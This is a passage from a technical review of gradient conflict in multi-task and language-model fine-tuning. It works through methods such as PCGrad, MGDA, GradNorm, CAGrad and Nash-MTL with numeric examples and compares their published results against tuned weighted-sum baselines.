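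Conflict can also vary between runs. *GRAIN* (2026) compares a failed and a successful run of the same model on the same data, which differed only in their random initialization. Groups of examples had opposing gradients, and the combined gradient was close to zero, on 43.2% of steps in the failed run and 12.4% in the successful one. The cancellation may have caused the failure or resulted from a run that was already going badly. Either way, one measurement from one run is weak evidence about the two objectives in general.

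The cosine also depends on the loss. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) models each response's gradient as a direction common to all tasks plus a remainder. Supervised fine-tuning averages over responses, so the common part remains and makes the cosine between tasks positive. The type of reinforcement learning that the paper analyses weights each response by its score relative to others for the same prompt. These weights sum to zero, so the common part cancels. By the same reasoning, DPO should cancel any gradient component that the chosen and rejected responses share. Two values could therefore look aligned under supervised fine-tuning merely because both sets of examples are chat responses, but look unrelated or opposed under DPO.

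### Opposing signs in the prompt-template study

Different conflict measures can also give opposite impressions of the same gradients. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned models on 48 datasets, presenting each example in several prompt templates. For instance, one template asks for the most plausible cause of an event, while another asks the user's question more conversationally. The task stays the same, so one would expect the gradients to agree.

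The templates' gradients agreed by the usual measure, cosine similarity. In two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the gradients of two templates averaged about 0.54. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis from the same project, points out that a method like PCGrad would not help here because the cosines are always positive. Yet on 57% of parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, at least one template's gradient was positive and another's was negative. Averaging the gradients also lost 18 to 20% of their length.

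These figures are close to what a cosine of 0.54 would produce anyway, though Sadrieh and Štefánik take them as evidence of interference. A parameter counts as contested if its gradient has opposite signs for any two templates, so the share grows with the number of templates, and each dataset had at least four. If each sign were chosen by coin flip, 87.5% of parameters would be contested with four templates. If the gradients' entries were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between templates, the expected share would be 60% for four templates and 67% for five. The lost length is also expected, since averaging four equally long gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.54 gives a gradient 19% shorter than each of them.

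The effect on performance is also doubtful. Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that putting all templates of an example in one batch works worse than using one template per batch, because it mixes conflicting gradients. But in their results, the mixed batches had a higher average score on two of the four models and a higher worst-template score on three. Mixed batches also contain fewer distinct examples, which could explain some of the cases where they did worse.

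A single figure for the whole model hides informative differences between layers. In the attention parts of the 8-billion-parameter model, the average cosine rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.60 in the last, and the share of contested parameters fell from 81% to 57%. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that early layers respond to the wording of a prompt and later ones to its meaning. But researchers who choose the layer after seeing the results have many chances to find an apparent effect, so a test of whether gradients predict value shifts should fix the layers beforehand.

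### What happens over a real training run

The first-order rule assumes that the step goes directly against the gradient. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which average each parameter's recent gradients and divide that average by the gradients' typical size. Parameters with small gradients therefore move further than they would under plain gradient descent.

Adam's rescaling of the gradient can reverse a step's effect on another objective. If A's gradient in the two-parameter example changes slightly to $(1, 0.1)$, its dot product with B's gradient is −0.4, so a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 still raises B's loss by 0.04. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same distance, and the gradient determines only whether each one rises or falls. With the same learning rate, both parameters fall by 0.1, and B's loss falls by 0.05 even though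 the gradients conflict.

The rule still works if one replaces $-\eta g_A$ with the step the optimizer takes, but many measurements use raw gradients instead. Sadrieh, for example, computed the conflict between templates from raw gradients, although the models were trained with AdamW. The problem also affects methods that remove conflict before the gradient reaches the optimizer. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) shows with a simplified model that the optimizer's output can conflict with the objectives again, and that this becomes more likely with stronger conflict, more tasks and more lag from averaging old gradients.

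Curvature is a further problem, because slopes change as the parameters move. Including it adds a term to the rule:

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_A^\top H_B\, g_A$$

The matrix $H_B$ describes how B's loss curves. In the earlier example, the step for A lowered the loss for trait C by 0.08. If the curvature of C's loss in the direction of that step were above 16, the second term would exceed 0.08 and C's loss would rise instead. At a tenth of the learning rate, the curvature would have to exceed 160 for C's loss to rise. Small learning rates make each step more predictable, but training then needs more steps, and the gradients change along the way.

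The total change in B is the sum of the changes over all steps, each with its own dot product. A measurement on the starting model gives only the first dot product. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and report tests that support this. The average cosine between templates in the smaller Llama model also stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 over 6,000 steps, and the kernel that Lu and colleagues measured changed little. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such stability when fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model. It shows that with an explicit penalty on distance from the pretrained model, training behaves like learning with the neural tangent kernel.

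In the failed *GRAIN* run, however, cancellation rose above 50% of steps late in training, while in the successful run it declined after about step 70. The stable cases mostly involve closely related material, such as rewordings of one task, and may not carry over to values like warmth and honesty. Measuring the dot product at several checkpoints would reveal any drift, but this requires training the model first, so the result can't be used to predict what that training will do.

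## How do PCGrad and its relatives change the update?

Multi-task optimizers replace the plain sum of the objectives' gradients with a different combination at every step, usually to stop one objective from improving at another's expense. In the two-parameter example, with $g_A = (1, 0)$, $g_B = (-0.5, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the baseline is the plain sum $(0.5, 1)$, which lowers A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 0.075.

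### GradNorm: balancing the sizes

In *GradNorm* (2017), Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of losses and adjusted the weights along the way, so that no objective would dominate the shared network. At each step, the algorithm measures the length of every objective's weighted gradient, usually on the last layer they share, and takes the average, $\bar G$. It also divides each loss by its starting value and compares the result with the average across objectives. This gives a number $r_i$ that is above 1 for objectives that are learning slowly. The target length for each gradient is then:

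$$\bar G \, r_i^{\alpha}$$

The algorithm moves the weights a small step toward these targets and rescales the weights to keep their sum constant. With $\alpha = 0$, all gradients should end up equally long, while a higher $\alpha$ gives longer gradients to objectives that improve slowly. If an objective stops improving altogether, GradNorm tends to keep raising its weight, which causes problems.

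GradNorm can keep a conflict from raising either loss, even though it never changes the angle between the two gradients. If B's gradient is four times as long, $(-2, 4)$, the plain sum raises A's loss by 0.1. Giving both gradients the same length makes both losses fall. With two objectives, this works to first order unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the sum of two equally long vectors points halfway between them.

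### MGDA: the shortest combination

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to deep networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights $\alpha_i$ that are never negative and sum to 1, and picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\rVert^2$$

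The weighted averages form a shape called the convex hull, which for two gradients is the line segment between their tips. In that case the weight on A has a simple formula, cut off at 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(g_B - g_A)\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A - g_B \rVert^2}$$

In the example, this is $1.75/3.25$, or about 0.54, and the update is $(0.31, 0.46)$. Its dot product with both gradients is 0.31, so both losses fall by the same amount. If the shortest vector is zero, then to first order no small step can lower every loss at once, and MGDA stops at this point, which is called Pareto stationary. There are usually many such points, including some where one objective is doing badly, and MGDA does not distinguish between them.

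MGDA also favours objectives with small gradients, whereas the plain sum favours those with large ones. When B's gradient is four times as long as A's, A gets 88% of the weight. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in image classification with two auxiliary objectives and only 500 labelled images. Adding MGDA reduced accuracy from 67% to 49%, apparently because it neglected the main objective.

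Noise is also a problem for MGDA. Its weights are a nonlinear function of the gradients, so errors from small batches do not simply average out. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) notes that running ordinary MGDA on batches biases both the weights and the update.

These methods also take more compute, because most of them need a separate backward pass for each objective. Sener and Koltun found a shortcut that uses activation gradients at the layer where the objectives split. On a problem with 40 objectives, it cut training time from 430 hours to 16 with no loss of accuracy. But the shortcut assumes that each objective has its own output layers, and honesty and warmth in a chatbot share the same ones.

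### PCGrad: projecting the conflict away

The name PCGrad stands for "projecting conflicting gradients." For each objective $i$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the objective's own gradient, $g_i$, and go through the other objectives in random order.
2. If $g_i$ has a negative dot product with another objective's original gradient $g_j$, remove the part that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

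3. If the dot product is zero or positive, change nothing.
4. After doing this for every objective, add the altered gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer.

The order in which PCGrad removes conflicts can change the update when there are three or more objectives, because removing one conflict can create another. On a set of 50 simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues got better results with a random order than with a fixed one.

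In the two-parameter example, the dot product is −0.5. Removing the conflicting part turns A's gradient into $(0.8, 0.4)$ and B's into $(0, 1)$, so the update is $(0.8, 1.4)$. The same update is a weighted sum of the original gradients:

$$\left(1 - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\right) g_A + \left(1 - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\right) g_B = 1.5\, g_A + 1.4\, g_B$$

Setting the loss weights to 1.5 and 1.4 would have produced exactly this step. With two objectives, PCGrad is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change with the gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for any number of objectives, where the random order of the projections makes the weights partly random. Anything PCGrad can do that fixed weights cannot must therefore come from changing the weights during training.

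The PCGrad update is also 44% longer than the plain sum. At the same learning rate, it lowers A's loss by 0.08 instead of 0.05, and B's by 0.1 instead of 0.075. Most of A's extra progress and all of B's come from the larger step, which a higher learning rate would also provide. Shrinking the update to the length of the plain sum leaves reductions of 0.055 for A and 0.069 for B, slightly better than the plain sum for A but worse for B.

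The optimizer may undo some of the lengthening. Under Adam, making every update 44% longer would have almost no effect. But conflict varies from step to step, so steps with strong conflict can still gain influence over the others. Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad's changes in magnitude and direction separately on robot tasks. Changing only the magnitude worked much worse than the full method, and changing only the direction also worked worse.

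PCGrad does little to correct differences in gradient size. With the longer gradient for B, its update is $(0.8, 4.4)$. A's loss now falls by 0.08 instead of rising by 0.1, but B's falls by 1.6, twenty times as much, which is the ratio of the two gradients' squared lengths. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which concerns networks that solve physics equations, derives this ratio for conflicting gradients in general. Its variant gives the projected gradients equal length, so the ratio depends on the original lengths rather than their squares.

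A developer may also want one objective to take priority. In *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024) leave one randomly chosen gradient intact at each step and project the conflicting ones. Objectives that need more help are more likely to have their gradient left intact. If B's gradient stays intact in the example, the update is $(0.3, 1.4)$. B's loss then falls by 0.125, as it would if B were training alone, and A's falls by 0.03. This seems a natural way to prioritize a value such as honesty over warmth, though the method has little effect when conflicts are rare.

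### When PCGrad should help, in theory

Yu and colleagues backed their three conditions for harm (conflict, unequal lengths and high curvature) with a theorem about when one PCGrad step reaches a combined loss at least as low as one plain step. The theorem measures how similar the gradients are in size by:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\lVert g_1 \rVert \lVert g_2 \rVert}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_2 \rVert^2}$$

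This equals 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. The theorem requires a cosine of $-\Phi$ or lower, so the more similar the gradients are in size, the more strongly they must conflict. It also requires high curvature and a learning rate of at least:

$$\frac{2}{\ell - \xi L}$$

Here $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the combined gradient can change, and $\xi$ is a non-negative number that depends on the two gradients.

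The condition on the learning rate weakens the theorem considerably. The theorem applies only at learning rates of $2/\ell$ or higher, where the plain step overshoots so far that it no longer lowers the combined loss. A smaller learning rate might have fixed the problem just as well. For very short steps, the condition on the cosine reverses, and PCGrad lowers the combined loss more than the plain sum does when the cosine is above $-\Phi$, meaning that the conflict is mild for gradients of those sizes. Even then, PCGrad's advantage comes only from its longer update, since no other direction lowers the combined loss faster than the plain gradient.

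Yu and colleagues prove convergence for two objectives with convex (roughly bowl-shaped), differentiable losses. If the learning rate is no higher than $1/L$, PCGrad ends up either at the minimum of the combined loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point the projections reduce both gradients to zero and training stops, even if following the plain sum of the gradients could still lower the combined loss. They consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. They also give a weaker result for losses that are not convex, as in real networks. No learning rate meets the conditions of both the convergence result and the theorem about a better step, because the theorem needs a rate of at least $2/L$.

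"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" tracked the first 100 iterations of training on two robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, to see whether the three conditions occur in practice. Curvature stayed positive and rose. Most steps with conflicting gradients met the condition on the cosine until the network began to learn the second task. This gives the hypothesis some support, but it comes from one pair of tasks and does not test the condition on the learning rate.

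### Gradient Vaccine, CAGrad and Nash-MTL

PCGrad acts only when the cosine between two gradients is negative, and then raises it to zero. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Vaccine* that zero is the wrong target for closely related objectives. In a translation model covering 25 languages, they found that gradients were more similar for related languages and many pairs had positive cosines, so PCGrad rarely did anything. It would leave a cosine of 0.1 between French and Spanish unchanged, even though that might be unusually low for such closely related languages.

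Gradient Vaccine sets a target cosine $\phi^T$ for each pair of objectives, and can do so separately for each layer. The target is a moving average of the cosines seen so far. When the current cosine $\phi$ is below the target, the method adds just enough of the other gradient to reach it:

$$g_i' = g_i + \frac{\lVert g_i \rVert\left(\phi^T\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-(\phi^T)^2}\right)}{\lVert g_j \rVert\sqrt{1-(\phi^T)^2}}\; g_j$$

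With a target of zero, this is PCGrad's projection. With a target of 0.2, A's gradient in the example becomes $(0.72, 0.56)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.4)$.

Conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad, starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update $d$ that does most for the worst-off objective:

$$\max_d \min_i\, g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert$$

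The developer chooses $c$, which sets how far the update may differ from the average gradient. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows very large the update's direction approaches MGDA's. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero if $c$ is below 1, the losses are smooth and the learning rate is small enough. CAGrad therefore keeps the original goal of a low average loss, unlike MGDA.

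In the example, the average gradient $(0.25, 0.5)$ lowers A's loss by 0.025 and B's by 0.038. CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ gives $(0.46, 0.69)$, which lowers both by 0.046. Part of the improvement again comes from taking a longer step.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nash-MTL, which chooses the update that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the objectives' improvements. Multiplying any loss by a constant doesn't change the update. With two objectives, the update points in the same direction as the sum of the two gradients after they are scaled to equal length.

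Once all the updates have the same length as the plain sum, the differences in the example are small:

| Method | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| PCGrad | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| Gradient Vaccine, target 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| GradNorm with equal lengths, or Nash-MTL | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| MGDA, or CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Every method gives up some progress on B to make more on A, and none lowers the combined loss more in a single step than the plain sum of the gradients does. Any larger benefit would have to come from many such steps leading the model to better parameters.

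### The original results in vision

Much of the early evidence comes from NYUv2, a collection of images of indoor scenes. Chen and colleagues trained one network to estimate depth, the orientation of surfaces and the positions of key points in a room. Compared with equal weights, GradNorm reduced the depth error from 0.658 to 0.629, the key-point error from 8.39 to 7.73 and the orientation error from 0.155 to 0.139. They then trained a new network with the weights fixed at their averages over a GradNorm run. The new network did slightly better than GradNorm on key points and orientation and slightly worse on depth. On this problem, finding good weights seems to have mattered more than changing them during training.

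Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on CelebA, where a network has to recognize 40 attributes in photographs of faces. MGDA's average error was 8.25%, compared with 9.62% for equal weights, 8.44% for GradNorm and 8.77% for separate networks. When Yu and colleagues reran the published MGDA code, they got an error of 8.95%. PCGrad's error of 8.69% was lower than that, but higher than the errors Sener and Koltun had reported for MGDA and GradNorm. The two MGDA results differ by 0.70 percentage points, which is more than PCGrad's result differs from either.

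Yu and colleagues also added PCGrad to MTAN, a network designed for multi-task vision, and tested it on the NYUv2 dataset. The score for labelling objects rose from 17.67 to 20.17, and the combination had the best result on eight of nine measures. They took the comparison figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. The training losses fell at about the same rate with and without PCGrad, but performance on new images improved on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that PCGrad reduced overfitting here and did not speed up optimization, although it was designed to solve an optimization problem.

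### Robot control and CAGrad's comparisons

The gains were larger in robot control. A network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller robot benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Separate networks for each task needed about 2 million more samples to do as well on the smaller benchmark and about 15 million more on the larger one.

Liu and colleagues later compared several methods on vision and robot control problems. For vision, the table shows how much worse a shared network performed than separate ones, averaged over all measures. For robot control, it shows the average success rate over ten runs. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes. The plain method for vision is MTAN with equal weights.

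| Method | NYUv2 shortfall | Cityscapes shortfall | 10 robot tasks | 50 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.6% | 22.6% | 49% | 36% |
| MGDA | 1.4% | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| PCGrad | 4.0% | 18.3% | 72% | 50% |
| CAGrad | 0.2% | 11.6% | 83% | 52% |

PCGrad again did much better than plain training on the robot tasks, although it no longer solved all ten. Its benefit on NYUv2 was less clear, since the score for labelling objects fell from 39.3 to 38.1 while surface orientation estimates improved. CAGrad did best in every column, but its lead over PCGrad on the 50 robot tasks was within the margin of error. For the vision tests, Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $c$ and kept the one with the lowest average training loss. PCGrad has no such setting, and nobody tuned the weights of the plain sum.

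### Translation and chemistry

Wang and colleagues' results are the closest to language model training. They trained a model to translate between English and four other languages, and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. For translation from English, the average score was 22.5 for plain training, 22.7 for PCGrad and 23.9 for Gradient Vaccine, while GradNorm and MGDA both scored below 21. Applying PCGrad to each layer separately raised its score to 22.9, so some of Gradient Vaccine's lead comes from being applied layer by layer.

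They had also used this small dataset to choose Gradient Vaccine's settings, including which languages to apply it to, which probably inflates the result. In a fairer test, they used the same settings on the 25-language dataset and got a smaller gain, with the average score for translation into English rising from 26.7 to 27.2.

In chemistry, differences in the scale of the losses may matter more than gradient conflict. Navon and colleagues trained networks to predict several properties of molecules and again measured the average shortfall relative to separate networks. The shortfall was 178% for the plain sum, 126% for PCGrad, 121% for MGDA, 113% for CAGrad and 62% for Nash-MTL. A simple method that only made training insensitive to the scale of each loss had a shortfall of 78%, much smaller than those of PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad. Well-chosen fixed weights can also correct for scale, so a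 plain sum with equal weights is a weak baseline for any of these methods.

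## Do these methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Most of the original comparisons used an equally weighted sum as the baseline. In 2022, two groups of researchers repeated them with stronger baselines, and most of the multi-task optimizers' advantage disappeared. One group tuned the sum's weights, while the other kept them equal and added ordinary protections against overfitting.

### Tuning the weights

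A setting of the parameters is Pareto optimal if no other setting improves one objective without making another worse. The losses at all such settings form the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs available to the model. Changing the weights in a weighted sum of the losses usually leads to a different point on the front. A multi-task optimizer might reach a trade-off that no weighted sum achieves, or it might reach one that a weighted sum with different weights would also have reached. We can't distinguish these cases by comparing the optimizer with an equally weighted sum.

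In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) could tell them apart because they traced the front. They trained small models to translate from English into French and one other language, which was Chinese, German or Romanian. They set the weights by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares and six learning rates. They ran MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods with the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps.

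For Chinese and German, every multi-task optimizer ended up on the same front as the weighted sums, in both training and test loss. In most runs, these methods barely changed the two languages' weights during training, so they behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

Romanian had about 600,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The training losses still formed a trade-off, but on test data a mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. Only the weighted sums found this mix, while the other methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

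The search for good settings used six runs for PCGrad and 54 for the weighted sum. Computing separate gradients cut the speed from about 12 training steps per second to 5, but the 54 weighted-sum runs still took nearly four times as long in total as the six PCGrad runs. The weighted sums matched the other methods' results, but a developer who can only do a few runs may care more about how well a method does without a search. Xin and colleagues suggest using the extra compute for a larger network instead. Without MGDA, a network with four times as many layers trained slightly faster than the small one did with it, and larger networks gave better trade-offs throughout.

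They also reran the CelebA test on face attributes. The table compares their test errors with the range that five earlier studies had reported.

| Method | Earlier studies | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 8.71–9.99% | 9.23% |
| PCGrad | 8.69–10.01% | 9.35% |
| MGDA | 8.25–10.82% | 9.53% |

Each method's results vary far more between studies than the methods differ within Xin and colleagues' study. They suspect poor tuning, and note that many published figures look like errors on validation data, which were lower in their own runs. In their translation experiments, trying a different set of three learning rates changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Repeating a run with new seeds, the usual check for reliability, would miss most of this uncertainty.

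### Adding ordinary regularization

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* reaches a similar conclusion with equal weights. Its baseline used standard regularization to reduce overfitting, including a penalty on large parameters, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and early stopping (keeping the checkpoint that did best on validation data). The other methods used the same regularization, and the strength of the penalty was tuned for each. No method consistently beat the plain sum on CelebA, Cityscapes or a test with two overlapping handwritten digits. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum.

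The reinforcement learning results are more surprising, because PCGrad's largest gains had been in robot control. The researchers stabilized the plain method by storing more past experience, penalizing large parameters and putting the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. It then matched PCGrad on the benchmark with ten robot tasks. On the 50-task benchmark, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and each run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain method. PCGrad's large lead in the earlier robot tests may therefore be largely due to a badly scaled baseline.

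These results don't prove that the methods are equally good. The CelebA comparison used only three runs per method, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. The earlier gains may also have been in the right direction, if multi-task optimizers reduce overfitting. When the researchers removed all regularization on CelebA, the plain sum and most of the other methods quickly drove the training loss of every task close to its minimum. That left little for a better optimizer to improve, and the main difference was that the plain sum began to overfit sooner.

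The paper argues that multi-task optimizers might act as regularizers because some can stop before they minimize the summed loss, and because PCGrad's random order adds noise. Another test used GradDrop, which randomly masks gradient entries where the objectives' gradients have opposite signs. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which casts doubt on the idea that removing conflict was what helped.

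The researchers call regularization only a partial explanation, and the Romanian experiment is some evidence against it. Good results there depended mainly on regularizing the smaller language, which the multi-task optimizers did poorly. The two studies also disagree about Cityscapes. Xin and colleagues found that the weights mattered a great deal, and most of the best trade-offs gave less than 0.2 of the weight to labelling objects. The other study found equal weights sufficient, but it allowed a different checkpoint for each performance measure, which hides some of the trade-off between tasks.

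### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

When all the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal trade-off minimizes some weighted sum. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so this guarantee can fail. Suppose a model can reach only three pairs of losses: $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$. The third pair is Pareto optimal, since each of the others is worse on one objective. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, its weighted loss is always 0.6. At least one of the other pairs always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third pair.

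Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that this happens even in a very simple network. A shared linear layer compresses the input to $q$ numbers, and each of $k$ tasks predicts a quantity from them through its own linear output. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its lowest loss at once. If $q$ is smaller, lowering one task's loss can raise another's because the shared layer has limited capacity.

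With $q = 1$, the shared layer amounts to choosing one direction, a vector $s$ of length 1. How well task $i$ does then depends on how much of its best possible linear prediction, $\hat y_i$, lies along that direction:

$$v_i = (\hat y_i \cdot s)^2$$

Higher values are better here. Because squaring discards the sign, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, one for each distinct pattern of signs, which makes four surfaces for three tasks. In one example, three of them meet at a balanced, Pareto-optimal point in a valley. The surfaces slope differently there, so for any weights, moving away from the point along one of them improves the weighted total. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement." It differs from gradient conflict because it compares the slopes of these surfaces rather than two objectives' gradients with respect to the parameters.

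For $q = 1$, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if one can reverse some of the vectors $\hat y_i$ so that no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart. This is always possible with two tasks, because reversing one vector is enough, but it quickly becomes unlikely as the number of tasks grows. A related condition applies when $q = k-1$. The proof that these conditions are necessary also assumes that the front is connected and that the meeting point lies in its interior, though Hu and colleagues can drop both assumptions for three tasks.

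They tested the theory on data from a robot, treating the prediction of each of three torques as a task, with $q = 1$. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the weighted sums mostly did well on only one or two of the tasks, while MGDA found balanced solutions. This advantage is real, but the setting is narrow. The network is linear, all tasks share the same inputs and a squared-error loss, and the proofs don't cover values of $q$ between the two extremes. MGDA also used the full dataset at every step, which avoids the bias that small batches introduce into its weights.

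Hu and colleagues do not dispute the translation results, but they argue that the convex guarantee cannot explain why weighted sums did so well in deep networks. As a remedy, they suggest keeping the weighted sum and choosing at random between two trained networks. In the example with three pairs of losses, a fair coin flip between $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives an average loss of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than the balanced option.

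### The cost of finding good weights

A more practical objection is that finding the weights takes many training runs. Trying every combination of nine relative weights for each objective after the first takes nine runs for two objectives and 6,561 for five, before any tuning of the learning rate. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive.

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) looked for ways to find good weights with less computation. Equal weights were rarely best across several image datasets. But the ranking of different weights often stayed the same across sizes of one type of network, so a developer could search with a small model and reuse the result in a large one. When there were many objectives, they used population-based training, which trains several models in parallel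 and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones.

Even a small search over weights can help. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) tried 20 sets of weights on Cityscapes. With equal weights, the shared network did 10.6% worse than separate networks, averaged over three tasks. With the best of the 20 sets it did 1.4% better, while GradNorm did 12.1% worse. On a larger driving dataset, the best weights again did slightly better than separate networks, and better than GradNorm and MGDA. These results may slightly overstate how well the weighted sum performs, since they are the best of 20. The search on the driving data also took about eight times as long as one GradNorm run.

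Yang and colleagues also found that good weights tended to make the objectives' gradients similar in length. Their method, AutoScale, uses this finding to choose weights during the first part of a run and then keeps them fixed, much like the early GradNorm experiment with averaged weights.

### Whether conflict explains interference

Changing the weights does not change the angle between two gradients at given parameter values, so the improvement on Cityscapes came without any direct correction of conflict. Royer and colleagues similarly found that network size and the choice of weights hardly affected gradient conflict, although both could greatly affect performance.

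Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) examined the link more closely in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* In one experiment, they trained a network to classify clothing in 25,000 images and added a second task with another 25,000. Correct labels on the second set improved test accuracy on the first, and shuffled labels reduced it. They then compared joint and separate training at equal training loss on the first task. Test accuracy already differed when that loss was more than 1,000 times its final value. The same early gaps appeared in four other settings, including a benchmark of language tasks. So the harm can't come simply from conflict preventing the network from fitting its training data.

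They next looked at three properties that earlier research had linked to poor test performance:

- sharpness, or how much the loss can rise after a small change to the parameters
- the variation in gradients between training examples
- early Fisher information, which is roughly how large the gradients are near the start of training when the labels come from the model's own predictions

None of these explained which tasks gained and which lost. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 20 classification tasks, joint training lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for fruit and vegetables and raised it by 3.9 for large herbivores. Sharpness increased in both cases.

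To study conflict itself, Mueller and colleagues chose three of the CIFAR-100 tasks as targets and trained each alongside different sets of other tasks, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. After every epoch, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 random batches. A lower cosine predictably went with greater sharpness, more variation in the gradients and higher early Fisher information, but the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For fish classification, the set of tasks with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

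However, this measure also depends on the number of tasks, because the combined gradient includes the target's own gradient, whose share shrinks as tasks are added. If all the gradients were equally long and perpendicular, the cosine would fall from 0.71 with two tasks to 0.22 with 20, without any conflict. Some of the apparent effect of conflict on the optimization path may therefore come from the number of tasks. This weakens the first finding more than the second, though a measure without this flaw could conceivably predict accuracy better. Mueller and colleagues also mention that Royer and colleagues found a partial correlation between performance and conflict at the start of training.

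The same study casts doubt on explanations of why multi-task optimizers sometimes help. The CIFAR-100 tasks that PCGrad affected ended with higher training loss but lower sharpness, whether their test accuracy rose or fell. Some methods behaved like early stopping, as the regularization account predicts, but the tasks where this happened did not reliably improve.

Interference can also occur when the average conflict is close to zero. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), predicting electrical resistivity and hardness together reduced accuracy, even though the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.0002. The researchers describe this as slight conflict, but the spread was 0.028, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. Unbalanced data look like a better explanation. The model explained 87% of the variation in hardness with 5,000 resistivity samples,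 but only 76% with 25,000.

### Conflict within parts of a multilingual model

Newer work on language models is more favourable to conflict correction. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (June 2026), Hoang, Zhao and colleagues treated each language as a separate objective. They found that conflict between languages was concentrated in certain layers, often early or late ones, so they applied MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad separately to each of the parameter blocks into which distributed training already divides a large model.

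They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 translated conversations and reasoning problems, each in eight languages. All three methods beat a plain baseline that used equal numbers of examples from each language in every batch. The average gain across four benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.8 points for the trained languages and 0.9 to 2.7 points for five languages absent from training. In a separate test on translation into English, the best method beat standard fine-tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points, depending on the model.

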